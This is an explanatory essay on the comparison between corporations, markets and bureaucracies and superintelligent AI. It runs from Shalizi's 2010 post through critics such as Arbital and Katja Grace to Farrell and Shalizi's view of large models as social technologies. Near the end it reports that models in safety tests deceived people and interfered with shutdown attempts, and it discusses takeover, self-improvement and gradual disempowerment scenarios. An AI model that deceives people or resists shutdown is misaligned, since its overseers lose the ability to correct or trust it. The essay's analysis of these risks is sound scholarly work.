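Sebastian Benthall gave the most detailed argument in *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The AI safety researcher Luke Muehlhauser had told him that organizations are less versatile than people, since they are rarely the best at composing music or proving theorems, and that skull size limits their members' brains, while an AI could fill a warehouse. Benthall answered that only the skills an organization needs for its goals should count. He also included an organization's computers as part of it, so it could fill a warehouse too. Because organizations can buy more computers and pay for AI research, he concluded that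 many of them already exceed human intelligence and are working to become more intelligent.

His rule about relevant skills makes the test too easy. By that standard a chess program is superhumanly intelligent, since chess is the only skill relevant to its task. The point about computers is stronger. One commenter objected that organizations suffer from severe diminishing returns as they grow, and another replied that they "rule the world anyway."

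In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) used the comparison to criticize people who fear AI. Elon Musk had imagined an AI that is told to pick strawberries and keeps improving itself until it covers the world in strawberry fields. Chiang thought technology companies already behave this way, and that their leaders had imagined the end of the world as "a form of unchecked capitalism, disguised as a superintelligent AI". That may explain why the fear appeals to them, but it isn't evidence that the fear is mistaken. Alexander replied that corporations and superintelligent AIs would resemble each other anyway, because both are non-human optimizers.

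### The case against the comparison

The fullest rebuttal is *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI safety. LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* dates most of the site's best material to about 2015 to 2017 and lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Paul Christiano among the contributors, but does not attribute this article to any one of them.

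The article compares corporations with superintelligences one ability at a time. Corporations far surpass individuals at work that many people can divide among themselves. Boeing, for example, can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had had to play Go in 2010, it could have done little more than choose its best player, who would have lost to the world champion. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet.

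A simple model shows why adding people helps so little with work of this kind. Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve, and a group always recognizes and adopts its best idea. On average, the best of 10 ideas is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above, and the best of a million is 4.9 above. Going from a thousand people to a million therefore adds only 1.7 standard deviations. Real groups do worse, because their members think alike and good ideas get lost. *The UFAI among us*, a LessWrong post that also treats corporations as AIs built from people, notes that corporations are good at passing information down a hierarchy and poor at passing it up.

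The Go example depends on its date of 2010, because in 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players. If an organization's computers count as part of it, as Benthall proposed, a firm became superhuman at Go that year. But the skill came from the program, so the win supports the view that computers can do what groups of people cannot.

Corporations also have no basic speed advantage over their members, because hiring more people does not make anyone think faster. They rarely improve their own thinking deeply, because most of it happens in human brains, which managers cannot redesign. Attempts at reform tend to produce more regulations instead of an intelligence explosion. Few firms even use internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on outcomes, and Arbital suspects the results would embarrass managers. A self-improving AI could rewrite its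 own algorithms, run much faster than a brain, and make copies of itself that cooperate perfectly.

The article's remaining argument is that a corporation with bad goals is much easier to restrain than a superintelligence would be. Tobacco companies have behaved like psychopaths, but they consist of people, who would mostly refuse to turn the human race, themselves included, into paperclips. Even in ordinary business, executives don't always serve the company's interest, since they may fear prison or be lazy. A firm also faces governments, rivals and a public of equal or greater intelligence, all moving at the same human speed. Arbital also warns against using the analogy to assume that superintelligences will be as safe as corporations have been, or to dismiss worries about AI on the grounds that corporations are the real danger. That dismissal fails unless someone first shows that superintelligence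 is harmless or unlikely.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, took the standard argument that superhuman AI would be disastrous and substituted corporations for AI. Most of the argument still applied, yet few people expect corporations to wipe out humanity. If corporations are safe because they consist of people, or because they are not smart or coherent enough, then people making the argument about AI have to state that difference explicitly. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, pointed out that governments would not let a company keep nuclear weapons, though some companies might want them. Corporations may therefore have a good record partly because governments are stronger and restrain them, but governments are bureaucracies too, and some have nuclear weapons.

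In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes speed, quality and collective superintelligence. AISafety.info explains that corporations come closest to the collective form, because they can design every part of a smartphone at once. But they could not write an operating system in a minute, however many people they hired, and ten thousand average physicists probably would not discover general relativity, as Einstein did. Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any present group, so today's corporations do not qualify. But he adds that humanity has grown so much since the Pleistocene that its collective intelligence might approach superintelligence by the standards of that time. Shalizi also compares the modern world with what came before it.

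### What reaches Shalizi's own claim

The points about Go, speed and self-improvement are strong objections to Benthall's argument and to Stross's "slow-motion AIs", but they do not apply to Shalizi, who never claimed that markets and bureaucracies think as people do.

Arbital's comparison also considers a single corporation, whereas Shalizi was writing about the whole system in which corporations compete. This difference matters because market prices can meet a standard that corporations do not. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes an efficient agent as one that never makes a mistake you can predict. According to Arbital, corporations fail this test, but the stock prices of large corporations pass it. On this narrow measure, the market outperforms both the firms in it and nearly everyone who tries to beat it, although a price cannot plan or act.

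The argument about human members does apply to Shalizi's essay, because it challenges the "implacable" drive to expand. People inside these systems can refuse to go along. One refusal may achieve little, since another supplier can take the order and another official can process the form. Refusal backed by law can achieve more because it also binds competitors. Nineteenth-century examples include the British Factory Acts and the abolition of slavery.

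In 2012 Shalizi still described the market as an "autonomous and deeply alien force" that people created and cannot escape, but he now thought they could set such powers against one another. For instance, governments could take some goods out of the market, and employees could gain a vote in how their firms are run. He expected many of these experiments to fail.

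## How is the essay used in arguments about today's AI?

In 2023 Farrell and Shalizi brought the idea of setting these powers against one another into the debate over large language models, the statistical models of text behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They have built on the 2010 post since then, and its central claim has changed in the process.

### From shoggoths to social technologies

Farrell and Shalizi (2023) wrote *Behold the AI shoggoth*, an essay for The Economist, in response to an internet joke about language models. In H. P. Lovecraft's horror novel *At the Mountains of Madness*, shoggoths are shapeless artificial servants that rebel against their makers. A popular drawing shows one behind a human mask with a smiley face attached. As Farrell explained at Crooked Timber, the mask stands for the training that makes a raw language model sound like a person, and the smiley stands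 for further training that discourages offensive or dangerous answers. The joke implies that the raw model underneath may one day turn on its users.

Farrell and Shalizi kept the image of the shoggoth but drew a different lesson from it. They wrote that people have lived among shoggoths for centuries, and call them the market system, bureaucracy and electoral democracy. They put language models in the same group because a model condenses more human writing than anyone could read, much as prices condense more economic knowledge than anyone could hold. Democracy was not on the 2010 list, although Shalizi had already called it a potential cold monster in 2012. According to the excerpts in DeLong's *Þe Music to þe Zombie Dance of Human Society Changes Its Key*, their essay ends with a description of how people "eke out freedom" by using bureaucracy to limit markets, democracy to hold bureaucrats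 to account, and markets and bureaucracies to restrain democracy. Farrell and Shalizi wanted to know how language models, the newest shoggoth, would alter that balance.

Shalizi added a qualification the next day in his blog post *On Shoggothim* (2023). He called language models "recent and still-minor members" of an older family of monsters, but noted that they take in the products of human intelligence, whereas markets, corporations and states "actually run on human beings".

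In March 2025 Farrell and Shalizi made the case to scientists in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), a paper in Science written with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. The paper leaves out the comparison to monsters. A cultural technology, such as writing or print, helps people pass on what they know. A social technology, such as a market, coordinates what they do. Large models combine the two. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants, which were part of the model's training text.

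The paper also predicted that AI would need efforts like those that gave print its editors and libel laws, and markets their deposit insurance and securities regulators. People had to fight for all of these over a long time.

The fullest statement is *AI as Social Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published on May 11, 2026. In it, Farrell and Shalizi cite the 2010 post twice, first to support their claim that the Singularity "began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution", and then to support the claim that the older systems have no intentions. They now add that existing AI has none either.

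### A Singularity that is still going on

The first of those citations changes Shalizi's claim. He wrote in 2010 that the Singularity "was over by the close of 1918", but the Economist essay dated its start to at least two centuries ago and gave no end date. Two weeks later, at Crooked Timber, Farrell attributed the new wording to Shalizi's post, which he misdated to 2012. In the same piece, he wrote both that the Singularity began two centuries ago and that it "already happened", so he had not yet settled whether it was over.

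In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell (2025) quoted Shalizi's post at length but told readers to "dump" the claim that the Singularity was over by the end of 1918. He instead described mechanized workshops, electricity, computers and AI as successive rounds of one "Slow Singularity", with people now somewhere in the middle of it. The 2026 essay accordingly describes AI as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution".

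Farrell wanted to avoid choosing between two well-known forecasts. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, imagines companies using AI to speed up AI research until, within a few years, humans can no longer control the systems. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, because organizations take a long time to adapt. Farrell objects to the second view because he thinks earlier technologies were never normal. They spread slowly because people had to reorganize their working lives and fought over who would benefit.

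The revision fits the economic record better than the original, since most of the rise in incomes came after 1918. It also suits the post's closing image of late afternoon. But it weakens Shalizi's joke that science fiction stories about a coming Singularity could be displaced memories of one that ended in 1918. If the Singularity is still going on, some of those stories might be early descriptions of its next stage. The revision is also hard to test, because almost anything AI does could count as another stage of an open-ended process.

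### The category error

Farrell and Shalizi consider it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Shalizi gives the technical argument in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). A language model assigns a probability to a sequence of words x₁, …, xₙ by multiplying the probability of each word given all the words before it:

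p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model to make its training text as probable as possible. A prompt fixes the opening words, and the model draws the rest at random, according to their probability given that opening. It can respond to new prompts because it treats similar openings alike, but this also loses some distinctions that matter.

Shalizi concludes that a language model has no beliefs, desires or intentions, and not even a goal in the sense that a thermostat has one. Telling it to act as an agent only makes it produce the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent. Worrying that it will grow into an uncontrollable intelligence makes about as much sense to him as nightmares about library card catalogs "going feral".

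This describes the first stage of training well, but developers then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to raise a score that may come from people's ratings or from a test of whether a program runs. Shalizi acknowledges in a footnote that training on human feedback deliberately moves a model away from the distribution of its original text. A model rewarded for completing tasks will tend to produce whatever completes them, even if few people have written anything similar. This makes the thermostat a closer comparison than Shalizi allows, though it doesn't give the model desires.

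The Science paper is more cautious than "On Feral Library Card Catalogs". Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day perceive the world, revise its beliefs and form new goals, since brains do. But they deny that large models are such systems, or that more data and computing power would turn them into agents.

William Cullerne Bown raised a different objection. He accepted the label "cultural technology" but not "social technology", arguing that a market produces a single number and an election a winner, whereas a language model can produce almost anything. Farrell replied that a bureaucracy's classifications also serve many purposes. That reply supports the comparison with bureaucracy but doesn't answer Bown's contrast with markets.

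### AI reports and officials who game the figures

If models are social technologies, the useful question is how they will work with existing institutions. Farrell and Shalizi concentrate on bureaucracy because some officials had begun to act on the opposite assumption. Shortly after Donald Trump won a second term, one of the two authors asked a person close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to shrink the federal government, whether firing so many experts would endanger national security. The person saw no problem, because they expected human-level AI to arrive in 2026 and force the government to eliminate most of the jobs anyway.

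The main example comes from China. Leaders in Beijing have trouble finding out what local officials are doing, so they have judged provincial officials by statistics such as economic growth. Officials whose careers depend on a statistic find ways to improve it, and their superiors then look for one that is harder to fake.

Now suppose the leaders ask a language model to read each province's internal documents and report on how well it is run. The officials under review control the people who write those documents. If a province has 100 reports and 10 of them describe failures, an official who orders 400 cheerful memos cuts the share describing failures from 10% to 2%. A model that is best at capturing common patterns may then mention the failures only briefly or not at all.

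The leaders could tell the model to look specifically for failures, or add complaints from the public to its sources. Local officials can respond to these measures too, and some have already used force to stop people from taking complaints to Beijing. Farrell and Shalizi do not predict who will win. The two sides would still compete over information, now through the model, and the outcome would depend as much on who controls the documents as on how good the model is. False reports can be deadly. In Maoist China, provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central government took grain based on the false figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

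Even with a perfectly honest record, officials would still have to choose between aims that have no common measure. During the Second World War, for instance, the American War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. An algorithm can maximize a score, but only after someone has made the political decision about how much each aim counts.

The authors expect AI to help with some administrative work. The branches of the American military use such different vocabularies that the Defense Department runs a program to standardize its terms, and language models are very good at translating between jargons. They also see a drawback, because a different word sometimes reflects a real difference in how a branch operates.

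They also expect people to have trouble explaining how AI has harmed them. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain elevator owners bought wheat by grade, then mixed in just enough good grain to move a poor batch into a more expensive category. Farmers knew they were losing money but struggled to organize against a system that looked purely technical. The categories inside a language model are even harder to describe, because many may not match any human concept.

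### Replies to the shoggoth essay

DeLong's one substantial criticism of the Economist essay was that it was too pessimistic. He thought the fear that these systems crush people was a third of the story, and the other two thirds were that they make people collectively far more productive and intelligent. Farrell replied that he and Shalizi agreed nobody could do without such systems, and that they wanted to move the debate away from both apocalypse and salesmanship. DeLong therefore disagreed with them mostly about emphasis.

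DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, adopted the comparison and extended it to ideologies, corporations and professions, calling them all "slow-AI" systems. But he thought the newest shoggoths differed from the old ones in being fast, adaptive and "potentially" autonomous. That concession weakens the comparison as a reply to people who fear AI, because they are afraid of its autonomy.

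In a passage quoted in the blog post *Some Monsters Are Bigger Than Others* (2023), the writer Daniel Davies read the essay as describing "a new technique for the amplification of management capacity". He suggested that the robots might be management consultants rather than overlords or colleagues. The blogger took the joke seriously, arguing that governments that hire consultants tend to get outsourcing and internal markets, so AI might spread one style of management everywhere. The blogger also denied that markets, bureaucracy and democracy hold one another in check, arguing that the market has dominated the other two since the 1970s. If so, AI would enter a system that is already out of balance.

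Davies returned to the subject in *middle management is what the other guy does*, where he listed five tasks that managers might hand to AI, from least to most uncomfortable for them. They already use it for the first, drafting marketing plans. The next three are hiring, negotiating with suppliers, and assigning staff to teams. The fifth is an email program with no address line, in which the AI decides who should read each message. Davies guessed, without survey evidence, that almost nobody would accept that one. If he is right, managers will protect their control over who knows what, and organizations will adopt AI more slowly than its abilities would permit.

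The most direct objection on behalf of people worried about AI came from Seth, a commenter at Language Log. He pointed out that markets, bureaucracies and democracies would all disappear if humanity did, whereas the AI that people fear could carry on without us. Another commenter, Jonathan Smith, replied that the essay had considered the idea of an independent AI and rejected it. Smith is right, but the essay's comparison with markets cannot by itself justify that rejection, because Seth's objection is that markets depend on people and the feared AI would not.

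### If institutions no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues treat the difference Seth describes as a threat within institutions. Like Farrell and Shalizi, they start with large systems such as the economy, culture and the state, and do not assume a sudden takeover by a hostile machine. Their abstract does not mention Shalizi, and Farrell and Shalizi do not list the paper in the references to their 2026 essay. But the two arguments overlap on a point made in *On Shoggothim*, that the older monsters run on human beings.

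Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. People exert some control openly, as voters and consumers, but much of the rest comes from firms needing workers and states needing taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The rulers in Tilly's history had to get money and men from their subjects, which gave the subjects something to bargain with. If AI does the work, a firm can prosper without employees and a state can tax the output of machines, so people would lose influence without any AI having planned it. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it, since anyone who keeps human staff will fall behind competitors.

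The possibility that AI will replace the people who work in institutions is a harder problem for Shalizi's position than the fear of a rebellious chatbot, because it doesn't require models to have intentions. It requires only the "implacable drive" described in the 2010 post and a cheaper substitute for those people. Replacing them would also remove the main safeguard against a system that treats people as straw dogs, which is that clerks and soldiers can refuse orders.

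Farrell and Shalizi come close to this danger when they quote Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan. Ball imagined executives telling millions of AI agents to jump and hearing them ask how high. Farrell and Shalizi answer that an administration built on language models will be harder to control than its critics fear or its supporters hope. That is some comfort to people worried about dictators, but not to people worried that the system will escape everyone's control.

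Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, offers a better answer. The scenario shows society sliding toward disaster without serious opposition, and its feedback loops only make matters worse. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organize and fight back, possibly before the most capable systems arrive. He calls this kind of social rupture a "social singularity", and the expectation of advanced AI could be enough to cause it. History partly supports him, since workers and voters have often forced institutions to change. But they did so while those institutions needed them, so opposition would have much more leverage if it began while people still do most of the work.

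### The evidence from AI systems

Shalizi wrote in April 2025 that large models would give people access to stored "intellect", a culture's accumulated conventions and methods, rather than to creative intelligence. He denied that the models reason or plan.

Three months later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Their scores were high enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so the models could not look up the answers, but they could use methods long established for such contests.

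These results are strong evidence against the claim that models cannot reason. They are weaker evidence about whether models are agents, because a system can evidently do mathematics without having purposes of its own. A story Shalizi tells illustrates this. In January 1956 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wanted to test a program for proving theorems in logic, but their computer had not arrived. They wrote the program's instructions on cards and handed them to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person followed one card, and the group proved theorems although nobody needed to understand the proof.

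Behavior is better evidence on that question. In safety tests, researchers have repeatedly seen models deceive people and interfere with attempts to shut them down. Farrell and Shalizi could reply that a market also frustrates attempts to control it without intending anything, and that "drive" is still a better word than "purpose". But a card catalog doesn't deceive people or resist control. If the reply is right, systems can do large-scale harm without being agents, so correcting the category error would leave much of the danger in place.

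Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt runaway self-improvement. In a passage that Farrell quotes, they argue that better technical design cannot remove the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI. For example, many parts of air traffic control still use mid-20th-century technology because reorganizing work around new tools is so hard. The argument is weaker for AI research itself, which happens largely inside a few companies that are eager to use their own inventions.

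In their 2026 essay, Farrell and Shalizi point to a further obstacle in government, where nobody has a general way to measure how well a model has balanced competing goals. A computer can verify a formal proof line by line, but the War Production Board could not have used a comparable test to decide how many trucks to take from farmers and give to the army.
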